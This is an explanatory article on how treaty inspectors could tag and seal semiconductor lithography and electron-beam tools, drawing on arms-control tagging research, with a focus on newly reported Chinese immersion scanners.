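# Inspector-applied tags and seals for identifying chipmaking tools

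## Why some chipmaking tools would need a tag from inspectors

An inspector-applied tag is a mark that an inspecting body fixes to a piece of equipment so that its staff can recognise that piece on a later visit. The practice comes from arms control and nuclear safeguards, where inspectors track weapons, containers and factory machines that belong to somebody else. United Nations teams tagged industrial equipment in Iraq in the 1990s, for example. Some proposals for limiting artificial intelligence (AI) by treaty would create a similar need in the semiconductor industry. Parties that agreed to limit the production of advanced chips would want a list of the machines that pattern those chips, and their inspectors would need a way to confirm that a machine is the one on the list. There appears to be no published field trial of a tag on such a machine, so any view of how well tags would work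 in a chip plant is inferred from other kinds of equipment.

The *host* is the state and the plant operator whose machine the inspectors visit. The *inspectorate* is the body that sends the inspectors. It keeps a *register* of machines with their tags, locations and histories. The inspectorate starts the register at the first visit, the *baseline inspection*, when inspectors list, describe and tag the machines they find.

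### What the machines do

A chip is a stack of patterned layers built on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, the plant coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, exposes the film to a pattern, washes part of the film away, and then etches or deposits material through the gaps. A *scanner* does the exposing by shining ultraviolet light onto a mask, a plate that carries the pattern at several times its final size. Lenses or mirrors then project a reduced image of the pattern onto one small field of the wafer. The mask and wafer move in step while a slit of light sweeps across the field, and then the wafer shifts so the scanner can expose the next field. The best immersion scanners from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market, expose 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

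How fine a pattern a scanner can print in one exposure follows roughly from

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

where the half-pitch is half the distance between repeating lines, λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle, and k₁ is a process factor that cannot fall below 0.25. Advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light of 193 nanometres. With air under the lens the aperture reaches about 0.93, which puts the floor near 52 nanometres. Immersion scanners hold a layer of water between lens and wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35 and lowers the floor to about 36. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and get down to about 10. (Labels such as "28-nanometre" or "7-nanometre" chips name generations of technology and no longer correspond to a length on the chip.)

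A plant can print features smaller than a single exposure allows by exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns. This multiple patterning is slow and costly, but SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, already uses it to make 7-nanometre-generation chips on immersion scanners it bought from ASML. An agreement that counted only EUV machines would therefore miss the machines China uses to make its most advanced chips.

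An *electron-beam system* uses one or more beams of electrons to write a pattern directly onto the film, without a mask. It produces very fine detail but works very slowly, because the beams have to cover the area bit by bit. Chip plants and their suppliers mostly use these systems to make the masks for scanners. Scanners can't print without masks, which is reason enough to count these systems. A system with enough beams could also pattern small numbers of wafers without a scanner.

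### What treaty proposals ask for

A draft treaty with commentary appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. The commentary on chip production suggests that monitoring begin with high-bandwidth memory (a component AI chips need in quantity), the fabrication of the main processors, and the later steps up to the assembly of servers, "along with key inputs such as EUV lithography machines". It recommends tighter limits on chipmaking equipment than on chips, because an AI chip is useful for a few years, whereas a production line can make chips for many. The concern is that a country could join the treaty, build up a chip industry under its protection and then withdraw. Parties could sell such equipment to one another but not to outsiders, so a machine could lawfully change countries,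 and a register would have to record the move.

The other proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in the United States. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) outlines a coalition led jointly by the United States and China. Its members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and ban concentrations of chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's top-end H100s outside monitored sites. To find hidden chips, the coalition would use supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, power consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites. For chipmaking tools, the agreement's main components include export controls on "chip manufacturing inputs".

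The If Anyone Builds It commentary on chip production and the proposal by Scher and colleagues both call for monitoring the supply of chipmaking machines. However, neither the commentary nor Scher and colleagues' list of main components includes a way to tell apart machines of the same model. Tags on lithography tools would be an addition to these proposals, though there are precedents in other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has relied on seals in nuclear plants for decades.

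The omission is easier to understand given the commentary's assumptions about the industry. The commentary calls the AI chip supply chain narrow, "relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate", partly because only ASML makes EUV machines. If a single company outside the host's control builds every machine that matters, its sales ledger already contains most of what a register would. That was still a fair description of EUV in 2026, when China had a prototype light source that had not yet exposed a wafer, but by that summer it was no longer a fair description of immersion DUV.

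### The scanners from Shanghai

On 27 July 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing immersion DUV scanners and planned to build about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. The next day, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has seven billion yuan (about US$1 billion) in registered capital from two state-owned shareholders. It absorbed engineers from SMEE, China's established scanner maker, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with ties to Huawei. It has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations. Its expected customers are the contract chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker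 CXMT.

All of this rests on unnamed sources, and the accounts do not quite agree. Reuters reported that the deliveries would come later in 2026. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna's first five systems had already been delivered. According to Tom's Hardware's survey of Chinese toolmakers, the first machines are for trials on production lines, not volume output, and nobody has shown one in public. The survey attributes the 2026 figure of about five to late deliveries of imported Japanese components, and calls 20 machines in 2027 ambitious. It also says that three earlier Yuliangsheng machines had reportedly gone to chip plants for testing by late 2025, and that SMIC may have been running one of them since that September.

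No newer public figure for Aishengna's output seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Taken at face value, the plan implies about 25 production machines by the end of 2027. The test machines might bring the total to 28, unless some of them are among the five. So few machines would be cheap to tag, but leaving a handful unregistered would be a serious error, and outsiders already disagree about how many there are.

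SMEE's own scanners make up a second, larger group. The company says its dry scanners are in volume production, with more than 90% of key parts from domestic suppliers, according to *重大突破！我国新一代光刻机模型亮相* (2026), a report from a Shanghai trade fair in November by the Chinese business newspaper 21世纪经济报道. Several run in leading Chinese logic and memory plants and have together processed over ten million wafers. These machines use longer wavelengths and no water, so an agreement on advanced chips might well exempt them. Inspectors would then have to make sure that an exempt machine was still the dry scanner they first saw.

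The evidence suggests that five unproven immersion scanners don't matter much yet. ASML deploys about 130 immersion systems in a typical year, and JP Morgan analysts told clients that a handful of tools is a long way from high-volume manufacturing, which depends on yield and reliability over thousands of wafers. But the proposals above are meant to last for years or decades, and since the end of 2025 China has required new chip plants to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers. The domestic share of the machines an inspectorate would have to list is therefore likely to grow.

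### Why a serial number is not enough

Industrial machines normally carry a serial number on a metal plate, and usually in their software as well. The serial number of an ASML scanner is useful to an inspector in China only because it leads to records that the host did not write, such as those of the machine's order, shipment, installation and service visits.

The host state owns the factory that makes Aishengna's scanners, and the factory stamps the plates and keeps the sales ledger in the same building. If the host wanted to run more machines than it declared, it could have a workshop copy a plate whose number is already on the register and screw the copy onto an unregistered machine. Both machines could then pass under one entry as long as inspectors never saw them at the same time. The host could also leave the plate off a scanner and send it to a site the inspectors don't know about.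 The ledger would show no gap because that scanner was never assigned a number.

The third possibility is that the factory issues the same number twice. This is the worst case, because neither plate is forged. Both are made from the same stock on the same engraving machine, and each has proper paperwork, so a laboratory could not tell which one is false.

In the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. If serial numbers run from 1 upwards without gaps and an observer sees a random sample of k machines, a good estimate of the total is m + m/k − 1, where m is the highest number seen. For example, if inspectors saw five scanners and the highest number was 20, they would estimate about 23 in all. The method worked because the German factories did not expect anyone to use the numbers this way. A host that knows inspectors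 will read its serial numbers can start a second series for the hidden machines, or number them from 1 again, and the estimate would then cover only the machines it chose to show.

### What a tag adds

A *tag* is a mark fixed to an item, or a feature of the item itself, by which inspectors recognise that item again. The *unique identifier* is the pattern or number in the tag that distinguishes the item from all others of its kind. A serial plate is a tag by this definition, but a poor one, because the inspectorate does not control it. The inspectorate therefore applies its own tag at the baseline inspection, records the identifier and takes the record home, so that the host cannot issue a second tag or edit the record. Some designs use an identifier that even its makers could not reproduce, such as mineral flakes scattered at random in clear resin.

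A host could cheat such a tag by counterfeiting or transfer. *Counterfeiting* means making a copy that passes as the original, which lets two machines share one entry, as a copied serial plate does. *Transfer* means moving the genuine tag to another item. For example, the host might move the tag from an old scanner to a new and better one, and send the old one somewhere else. The number of tags would still be correct, but the tag would be on the wrong machine. The tag therefore needs an identifier that is hard to reproduce, and it must also break or show visible damage when someone removes it, because a hard-to-copy tag that peels off cleanly could still be transferred.

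A *seal* shows whether something has been opened or removed, whereas a tag identifies it. A seal does not prevent opening or removal. On a scanner, it might show that nobody had taken out a tagged part since the inspectors' last visit, or that a machine the host had declared shut down had stayed shut down.

Inspectors at a chip plant would want to know whether a machine is the one they saw before, whether anyone has opened it since, and whether the host has other machines that it never showed them. A tag helps with the first question and a seal with the second. Neither can reveal a scanner in a building that inspectors have not entered. To find one, they need other means, such as the intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections that Scher and colleagues would use to look for chips.

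Tags make an undeclared machine easier to recognize, though they don't help inspectors find it. Suppose inspectors on a challenge inspection find a scanner of a type that the agreement covers. If no machines carry tags, the host can claim that it is declared machine number 14, which moved last month, and the inspectors must look for number 14 elsewhere before they can contradict the host. If every declared machine has a tag, the inspectors can tell on the spot that a scanner without one is a violation, or at best a new machine that the host was late in declaring.

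### Would anyone lose track of a 180-tonne machine?

Tagging lithography machines may seem unnecessary, because they are so large, delicate and few that the industry would be likely to hear if one were moved. ASML made nearly this argument in public in June 2026, after Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had asked the company's leadership whether one of its EUV scanners had reached China, where it has never been allowed to sell them. As Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, the company replied that the machines are about the size of a school bus, weigh some 180 tonnes and need constant servicing, so one could scarcely be moved, let alone run, without ASML knowing. Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* (2026) adds that an EUV scanner has 100,000 components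 and travels by air on several planes.

ASML made a more detailed case in a document it circulated among officials in Washington after a meeting with Lutnick in April. According to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026), the company counted 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 decommissioned, none of them in China. It said it can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" across the fleet, and that customers cannot relocate a machine without its help. In an interview reported in the Chinese press on 2 December, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, still maintained that the company knows where every EUV machine is and how it is running (驱动之家, *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆*, 2026).

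This is a good answer to Lutnick, but it depends very little on the machines weighing 180 tonnes. ASML knows there are 340 machines because it built them all. It knows where they went because customers cannot move or reinstall them without its help, and it knows they are still there because it receives data from them and its engineers keep visiting. An inspectorate dealing with Aishengna would have none of these advantages. It would have to rely on a state-owned company to declare the number of machines. Any data link would run through the host's network on the host's terms, and the service engineers would work for the host.

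The claim that big machines are hard to move in secret is probably right for moves across a border, but it is much weaker for moves within one country. A convoy from a Shanghai factory to a Chinese chip plant passes no foreign customs officer, and a machine that is flown on several planes can evidently be taken apart. The 180-tonne figure is also for EUV scanners. Immersion DUV scanners weigh less, and electron-beam systems weigh even less.

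A host could also secretly replace a declared machine with another of the same model. Suppose inspectors see an immersion scanner in a certain bay in March. Before they return in September, the host sends it to an undeclared plant and installs a new scanner of the same model in its place. Chip plants receive large crates all the time, so the delivery would not stand out. The number of scanners would be the same, and inspectors who identified machines by location would miss the swap. A camera on the bay might catch it if the camera ran without a break for six months and nobody tampered with it. With a tag, inspectors would only need to compare the tag they found in March with what they found in September.

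ASML's records did not end the June dispute. US officials kept telling reporters, anonymously, that the company had shipped EUV-related equipment to China. They produced no evidence and ASML denied it, but as Bloomberg put it, in a phrase Gore-Langton repeats, the company had to prove a negative. If all 340 machines had carried tags, inspectors could have confirmed ASML's list machine by machine without taking the company's word. They could not have ruled out a 341st machine or settled the dispute over components. A 341st EUV machine is implausible, since only ASML could have built it, but Aishengna could build an extra scanner without much difficulty.

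The objection does hold for machines that ASML built and still services, where a tag would only add to a good existing source of information. Most of the immersion scanners in China are ASML's. But the company's knowledge of even these machines is becoming less complete. Tom's Hardware notes in its survey that Chinese plants have been reworking older ASML machines with third-party engineers and grey-market parts. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would also stop the servicing of immersion scanners already installed at five Chinese firms. If it passed, ASML's engineers would no longer see those machines, and its records of where they are would gradually go out of date. An inspectorate that meant to tag them would do well to hold its baseline inspection while ASML can still identify each one.

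## Choosing a kind of tag

The choice of tag depends mainly on how much the host would gain by cheating, how long it is alone with the tag, and whether the tag may touch the machine. Keith Tolk, who worked on arms-control tags at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, started with motive and access in *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components* (1992). Motive determines how much a host might spend, first on learning to copy a tag and then on each copy. Tolk thought spending could reach several million dollars per tag for some systems. Access determines how much time the host has. A fairly simple tag will do if the item is under constant, reliable supervision, but an item left with the host for a long time needs a much more secure one.

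Scanners are a hard case on both counts. An immersion scanner costs tens of millions of dollars, so a host that wanted one more scanner than it was allowed could justify spending millions on a forged tag. It would also have the real tag to itself for months between visits. But the inspectorate can afford a good tag. Steve Fetter and Thomas Garwin suggested in 1989 that a tagging system might reasonably cost a few percent of the value of the weapons it covers, according to *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (DeLand, Glaser and colleagues, 2017). A few percent of a scanner's price is more than any of the tags below is likely to cost.

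Whether a tag may touch the machine is more a matter for negotiation. DeLand and colleagues expect that states may refuse tags on nuclear warheads for reasons of safety and secrecy. The problem is milder for copper canisters of spent nuclear fuel, where an engraved or attached mark might start corrosion (Clementi, Littmann and Capineri, *Comparison of Tagging Technologies for Safeguards of Copper Canisters*, 2018). A chip plant's operator would worry about flakes or vapours from a tag reaching the optics or the wafers. But a scanner is large and has plenty of structure away from both, so a host that wants the agreement to work would probably accept a small tag somewhere on it.

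### What a forger can copy

Tolk credits four principles of copying to Don Bauder, who began this line of work at Sandia:

1. Anyone with the same technology can duplicate a pattern made to a specified design.
2. A forger can duplicate any surface feature, at every magnification that is practical for field use.
3. A forger can duplicate any two-dimensional pattern, however complicated.
4. The hardest pattern to copy is a multidimensional one produced by a random process.

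Tolk's example of a copied design is the credit card hologram, which forgers in Hong Kong had recently reproduced. Flat patterns are vulnerable because a good enough photograph captures everything in them and a good enough printer can reproduce it. A host with a chip industry is unusually well equipped to do this. Electron-beam systems can write arbitrary flat patterns with details measured in nanometres, and etching can turn such a pattern into surface relief. A printed tag that would be secure on a tank might therefore not be secure on a chipmaking tool that could be used to forge it.

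A random pattern has no design to steal, and depth makes it even harder to copy. A reflective particle tag is made of mineral flakes in clear resin. Each flake shines only when its facets reflect light towards the camera, so different flakes shine when the light moves. A forger would therefore have to set thousands of flakes in the right places and at the right angles. Tolk wrote that nobody had demonstrated a practical way to copy a properly designed tag of this kind. He was describing his own laboratory's product, and the principles are based on experience and could be overturned by better tools, but the reasoning seems sound.

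Inspectors need a reader and a stored reference image to check a random pattern. For jobs that need less security, Tolk preferred holograms and other tags that inspectors can check by eye.

Tolk considered a feature of the item itself, such as a random pattern in the wall of a container, the safest protection against transfer. A tag whose adhesive is part of the random pattern is almost as good, because breaking the bond also breaks the pattern. Several of the designs below are hard to copy but do not protect against transfer.

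### Tags that use sound

In 1989 the US Defense Nuclear Agency hired a contractor, BDM, to help develop and test tags for the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which would limit American and Soviet missiles. The budget ceiling for the work grew to about $11 million. *Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dressel, McCann and colleagues, 1994) reports the results. START is a reasonable model for scanners because it covered a fairly small number of very valuable items held by a capable rival. Agreements on tanks or chemical shells cover far more items of less value, and can use weaker tags.

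A tag reader can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept a different tag as the original (a *false acceptance*), which lets cheating go undetected, or report the original as a different tag (a *false rejection*), which makes an honest host look like a cheat. With only a couple of dozen machines on the register, even one false rejection could cause a diplomatic dispute.

Pacific Northwest Laboratories had developed an ultrasonic reader for the composite casings of missile motors. The materials inside a composite are arranged randomly, and sound reflects where they meet. The reader scanned a patch two inches square, recorded 10,000 echoes, and compared slices at chosen depths with those from the first visit. The identifier is inside the material, so a host could not peel it off or easily copy it.

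Hill and colleagues found that the reader was unlikely to mistake one sample for another. But in some trials, two readings of the same patch differed about as much as readings of different patches. The main causes were differences between operators and small errors in placing the scanner, and the problem was worse on fibreglass than on graphite composite. Nobody knew how the readings would change over years. Pacific Northwest itself recommended putting the hardware on hold, and the agency did not pursue it further.

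We can infer little from these results about the metal parts of a scanner, because Hill and colleagues concluded that each material would need its own evaluation. For metal, Clementi and colleagues describe using a 10-megahertz probe to read the irregular gap that welding leaves between the lid and the body of a copper canister. First tests on welded lids found features that could distinguish one canister from another. Their evidence does not justify their claim that this is the only method in their comparison that a forger could not reproduce, and Littmann has a patent on ultrasonic identification of containers. They are also inconsistent about reflective particle tags, which they mark as insecure against falsification in their table but call proven against counterfeiting in their text. Still, a weld in a scanner's frame might make a good identifier if inspectors had a jig to put the probe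 back in exactly the same place.

Acoustic resonance tests the whole object. Los Alamos National Laboratory attached one transducer to an item, swept it through a range of frequencies, and used a second transducer to record which frequencies made the item ring. A scan took ten seconds or less. In July 1992 BDM and Los Alamos collected more than 1,000 sets of readings from 16 missiles and missile stages at Hill Air Force Base in Utah. Repeat readings matched well if nobody touched the equipment, but much less well after someone removed and replaced the transducers. Readings of the same object were on average more alike than readings of different objects, but not by enough to identify any object with confidence.

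The method did work very well for examining chemical warheads, because different fillings change how a shell rings. That sensitivity would be a drawback on a scanner, because engineers replace modules throughout the scanner's life and each new module could change the resonances of the whole machine. A plant may also object to anyone shaking equipment that has to position wafers to within nanometres. Resonance might work better on a single solid part, but transducer placement would still be a problem.

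### Electronic chips and diodes

An electronic identity tag is a small chip that holds a number and sends it to a reader by touch or radio. It is cheap and quick to read, and it can store a machine's location and inspection history. Radio versions need no line of sight, which would be useful in a crowded plant.

Hill and colleagues reviewed a secure design from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory called Cornerstone. It encrypted its data three times with the then-standard cipher, and a built-in sensor could detect movement of less than ten microns. They also surveyed commercial chips and found that none had much protection against tampering. Manufacturers told them the market for secure tags was too small to justify the cost.

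The basic difficulty is that the identifier has no physical connection to the machine. Unlike a resin tag, whose pattern breaks when someone breaks it off a surface, a chip can be moved with its number intact. Someone might also copy the data to a second chip. BDM sketched some untested remedies, such as burying the chip in tamper-evident tape with fragile wires above and below it, so that lifting the tape would cut the power or alter the data.

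Intelligence agencies also worried that someone could use electronic tags to gather data covertly. The programme excluded such tags from BDM's own design work for START on security grounds. Chip plants guard their process data closely and would probably object to a foreign chip with a radio for the same reason. An electronic tag therefore makes more sense as a label that helps inspectors find the right record than as proof of identity.

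The diode tag was an attempt to give an electronic tag a physical identifier. The Idaho National Engineering Laboratory mounted a network of diodes on a ceramic board and swept it with microwaves between 2.7 and 4.0 gigahertz. Diodes distort the signal and send back multiples of its frequency, and small differences between the networks make each response distinctive. However, the response changed greatly with temperature, and someone could move the stiff board from one item to another without leaving a trace. To prevent such transfers, BDM then glued the components directly to the item's surface. The signal became weaker, the temperature problem remained, and none of the alternative ways of comparing readings could correct for it.

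Temperature would matter less in a chip plant, where air temperature stays within a narrow range all year, although parts of a scanner warm up in use. But there's little reason to revive a tag that never got beyond proof of concept and requires aiming microwaves at a machine full of sensitive electronics.

### Microscope images and tamper tape

Pacific Northwest also proposed photographing a printed label through a microscope. Printing is never uniform, so two labels with the same bar code differ in fine detail. Inspectors would lay the new image over the reference image on a screen and judge whether the two matched. BDM saw a demonstration but never had the equipment to test, and worked from images the laboratory supplied. Hill and colleagues found some differences too subtle for people to judge consistently, and recommended that a computer score the match. The detail inside the printed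 bars varied from label to label, but the areas outside them looked much the same throughout a print run.

They thought the method suited large inventories that need moderate security. It is weaker for scanners because Bauder's principles rule out relying on a flat print, and the image doesn't show whether someone has moved the label to another machine.

Tamper tape addresses the movement problem because it is a layered adhesive label that tears or comes apart when someone lifts it. Pacific Northwest worked with the manufacturer 3M to add a disc of the same reflective mineral that Sandia used in its resin tags, which gave each label a random pattern. In BDM's tests on several materials, labels came off fibreglass easily even after 72 hours and took more than 48 hours to bond to painted aluminium. They would not stick to a surface chilled below freezing, but bonded very quickly to one heated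 to 46°C.

BDM then tested six labels with particle discs. The computer scored how closely two images matched, and a label needed at least 0.63 to pass as genuine. The three labels with dense particles passed at every temperature. The three with sparse particles failed at −10°C, and also at room temperature when the reference images were taken before the labels were applied. Scores improved when the reference image showed the label in its final position. More worrying, extreme cold made the disc so brittle that it peeled off easily, which could let a forger try to transfer it.

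BDM had earlier rejected this kind of tag for START. Its engineers doubted that the pattern would stay stable in a flexible tape, and had limited confidence that inspectors could detect tampering by an adversary with unlimited resources. Both doubts apply to a state-backed scanner maker. But tape is the easiest of these tags to apply in a clean room, because it needs no liquid resin or curing lamp, and the room's steady temperature avoids the worst of tape's problems in cold weather. It would be a reasonable temporary tag, for example on a new machine waiting for a permanent one.

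### The Buddy Tag

A Buddy Tag stays beside an item and never touches it. Sandia proposed the idea in the early 1990s for missiles, and researchers from Sandia and Princeton University later revived it for warheads. The inspecting side provides exactly one tag for each item the host declares, and the host keeps the tags near the items.

When inspectors announce a visit to a site, traffic in and out stops. The host sets out its tags, and a motion sensor inside each one records whether anyone moves it before the inspectors arrive. The inspectors check that the tags are genuine and have not been moved, then count tags and items, and any item without a tag is a violation.

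*A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept* (Glaser, DeLand and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a host that declares 50 warheads but keeps 60 at two sites. Similarly, suppose a host declares 20 scanners and receives 20 tags, but runs 24 scanners, with 12 in each of two plants. If it puts 12 tags in one plant, it has only 8 for the other. Inspectors who pick a plant at random have at least an even chance of finding too few tags. Without tags, the inspectors would count 12 scanners at either plant, which would not reveal the extra four if the host had declared only a national total.

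The 2017 prototype contained a small hobbyist computer and a motion sensor, which Glaser and colleagues had priced at $8,600. The prototype was supposed to report any move of more than a metre and ignore anything under 75 centimetres. DeLand and colleagues admit these figures were somewhat arbitrary. Telling slow, deliberate movement from ordinary vibration remained difficult. The team had not yet checked the design against all its requirements, run an exercise with several tags, or studied how a cheat might defeat it.

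A Buddy Tag cannot identify a particular machine, because any tag can stand for any item. This is by design, so that a host can move warheads without revealing which one went where. But if a host replaced a declared scanner with another between visits, inspectors would not detect the swap from the tags, because the number of scanners would still match the number of tags. Glaser and colleagues also acknowledge that a host could put mock-ups in place of real warheads and hide the originals. A mock-up scanner would be harder to pass off as real, because inspectors could ask to see it expose a wafer, but a host could still replace a new scanner with an old one.

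The Buddy Tag also solves the problem that warheads are small enough to move between sites while inspectors are travelling, so one count can be out of date before the next begins. Scanners mostly don't have this problem because they take weeks to take apart, move and set up again. Inspectors could visit every declared plant in turn and still get a fairly reliable total. Buddy Tags might be useful if a host refused all contact with its machines, but they would not give the inspectorate a register with a history for each machine.

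### Surface fingerprints

Instead of attaching a tag, inspectors can identify a particular machine by irregularities already on its surface. An early commercial system, from research at Imperial College London, used a laser to read a material's natural texture. *Laser surface analysis spotlights counterfeiters* (2007) reports that the system needed nothing added to the item.

The closest industrial precedent is the tracking of steel cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. *Automatic laser-based identification for UF6 cylinders* describes a laser system on trial in a working facility, where it could monitor every transfer of cylinders between process areas. The system recognised each cylinder by the three-dimensional microstructure of its surface, which according to the paper survives even extreme conditions. This is in some ways a better model for a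 chip plant than a missile base is, because the inspectors were following an operator's own equipment through an industrial process.

Even when a cylinder has a fingerprint, transport standards still require a metal nameplate with its owner and serial number. WNTI's *UF6 Cylinder Numbering* (2026), a standard from the nuclear transport industry, recommends a common number format because none existed. Inspectors use the number to find the cylinder's record and the fingerprint to check that the cylinder matches it.

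Inspectors could also take a fingerprint from the engraved serial number itself. *Coherent scanning interferometry for copper canister authentication and applied forensics* examines whether the scratches that an engraving tool leaves at the bottom of each character could identify a fuel canister. The instrument uses the interference of light to measure height, with a resolution finer than a nanometre. If a factory issued the same serial number twice, the two plates would have different scratches even if the same machine had engraved them, so inspectors could tell which plate they had seen at the baseline inspection. The host could still unscrew that plate and put it on another scanner. Fingerprinting a patch of the scanner's main frame would be better, because the host would have to move the frame too.

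The main objection is Bauder's principle that a forger can copy any surface. He was thinking of the magnifications practical in the field around 1992, and instruments have improved since. A forger would now have to reproduce very fine relief on a heavy metal part, which is much harder than on a flat silicon wafer. But chipmakers have better tools for making fine relief than almost anyone, and there seems to be little public evidence on whether they could copy such a surface. The other concern is that cleaning, corrosion or a technician's spanner could spoil the patch in ordinary use, leaving an honest host with a machine that no longer matches its record.

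A *physically unclonable function* is an object whose random structure gives a characteristic response to each stimulus, and which even its maker cannot reproduce. A reflective particle tag fits this description, with the direction of the light as the stimulus and the pattern of bright spots as the response. Some chips use the same idea, deriving a secret key from tiny accidental differences between their transistors, so copying the contents of the memory is not enough to copy the chip. Such a chip would make an electronic tag much harder to counterfeit, but the host could still move the whole chip to another machine.

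The old principles can still apply to tags made from new materials. Clementi and colleagues discuss tags made from clusters of gold or silver nanoparticles coated with dye, which produce a distinctive spectrum under a laser. Because the tag's maker chooses the dye, a forger who worked out which one was used could make a matching batch.

For scanners built and serviced inside the host state, a reflective particle tag on a major structural part looks like the best main tag. Hill and colleagues recommended layering devices so that a cheat has to defeat two or more. A surface fingerprint taken beside the tag would be a cheap second layer. The ratings below are estimates for a scanner, based on results from other equipment.

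| Option | Resistance to copying | Resistance to transfer | Contact with the machine | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective particle tag | High | High if the resin bonds well | Permanent resin patch | Ten prototype systems built for START |
| Ultrasonic reading | Probably high | High, if read from a main part | Probe during reading only | Tested on composites; early tests on copper welds |
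| Acoustic resonance | Unknown | High, but part changes may alter the reading | Transducers during reading only | Field trial could not identify individual missiles |
| Electronic identity chip | Low to high, depending on design | Low without added protection | Attached device | Commercial, but secure versions need development |
| Microscope image of a label | Moderate at best | Low unless the label breaks on removal | Attached label | Demonstrated, with little testing |
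| Diode tag | Uncertain | Low on a ceramic board | Attached circuit | Proof of concept, not pursued |
| Tamper tape with particle disc | Fairly high | Moderate | Adhesive label | Small laboratory tests |
| Buddy Tag | Depends on the identifier on its case | Not applicable, since any tag can stand for any machine | None | Prototype |
| Surface fingerprint | Uncertain against a chipmaking state | High on a main part, low on a removable plate | None, or reader only | Industrial trial on uranium cylinders |

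## Applying and reading a reflective particle tag

Sandia began work on the reflective particle tag in the mid-1980s, when the US Department of Energy hired it to find a way to mark the first-stage motors of long-range missiles. START would let each side keep some missiles, so an inspector who found one would need to know whether it was permitted. Fuller, who managed the research for the department from 1990 to 1992, writes in *US START TID Development Program* (2006) that the designers assumed the other side would know exactly how the tag worked, could spend without limit on beating it, and would be alone with it between inspections.

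Lawrence Livermore defeated Sandia's first version in 1988 or 1989, in a test for the US military's Joint Staff. The embarrassment seems to have led to more funding, and the department began assigning one laboratory to attack another's designs. Sandia's improved tag survived an attack by Livermore, and a government working group accepted it in 1991 or 1992.

US negotiators demonstrated the tag to the Soviet delegation in 1989, according to Hill and colleagues. But the START treaty that the two countries signed in July 1991 did not use it. Instead, each country would supply and apply its own non-repeating identifiers, and the other side's inspectors would have the right to read them. The United States had spent about $30 million over six years on high-technology tags, but Fuller thinks one or both governments may have found them too complicated or too intrusive. A chip agreement that copied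 the START arrangement would bring back the problem of a factory issuing the same number twice.

The US government classified much of this work, especially the methods that defeated tags, so outsiders can't tell what flaw Livermore found in the first version or check that Sandia fixed it. Sandia's later papers describe the tag as proven against copying and undetected removal, but Sandia developed it and so isn't neutral. Fuller concluded that the most secure approaches were active electronics and features buried in the item or spread throughout it, but he isn't neutral either, since he came from Pacific Northwest, which developed the rival ultrasonic tag.

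### Making the tag

The inspector first prepares the surface. In a 2010 Sandia paper, *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication*, Merkle, Horak and colleagues lightly abraded the surface and wiped it with propyl alcohol. The inspector then marks off a small area, daubs on a mixture of clear resin and mineral flakes, and hardens it with a portable ultraviolet lamp. By 2010 a compact battery-powered lamp could do this within a few minutes. Sandia's original tag was a strip three-quarters of an inch wide, with a clear protective coat on top and printed marks for lining up the reader.

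The flakes are specular hematite, a form of iron oxide that breaks into pieces with flat, shiny faces. Tolk explains that Sandia chose it mainly because the pieces are irregular, so each tag has more detail for the reader to record and a forger to copy. The flakes in the 2010 work had a mean diameter of 177 micrometres, with a standard deviation of 88. Flakes made up 72% of the older recipe by weight but only a little over a third by volume, because hematite is nearly five times as dense as water. This leaves room for light to get in and out between them.

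While wet, the resin must be thick enough to hold each flake at whatever angle it landed. Once hard, it must keep the flakes from shifting for years and grip the surface so well that it breaks into small pieces if someone tries to peel it off. Sandia started with a single acrylic resin and later changed to an equal blend of two commercial ones. Hill and colleagues found that the blend was simpler to apply, hardened faster, gave brighter reflections and was harder to tamper with.

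Ultraviolet light never hardens the resin completely, because the flakes shade the resin underneath them. Merkle and colleagues therefore tried a two-part epoxy that comes ready-mixed with flakes in a single-use pack and sets in about five minutes without a lamp. The epoxy might suit a chip plant better, since stray ultraviolet light is unwelcome around light-sensitive film. However, the laboratories had done their security testing on the older resin, and Merkle and colleagues warned that the epoxy would need its own vulnerability assessment.

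### How well it holds

Merkle and colleagues tested the older resin by embedding a small plunger in a thin layer of it and measuring the force needed to pull the plunger out. They repeated this on aluminium, stainless steel, painted metal, circuit board and other surfaces. Resin with the full 72% load of flakes was the weakest, at below 2.5 pounds per square inch, but its results were the most consistent at room temperature. Resin without flakes was several times stronger on some surfaces.

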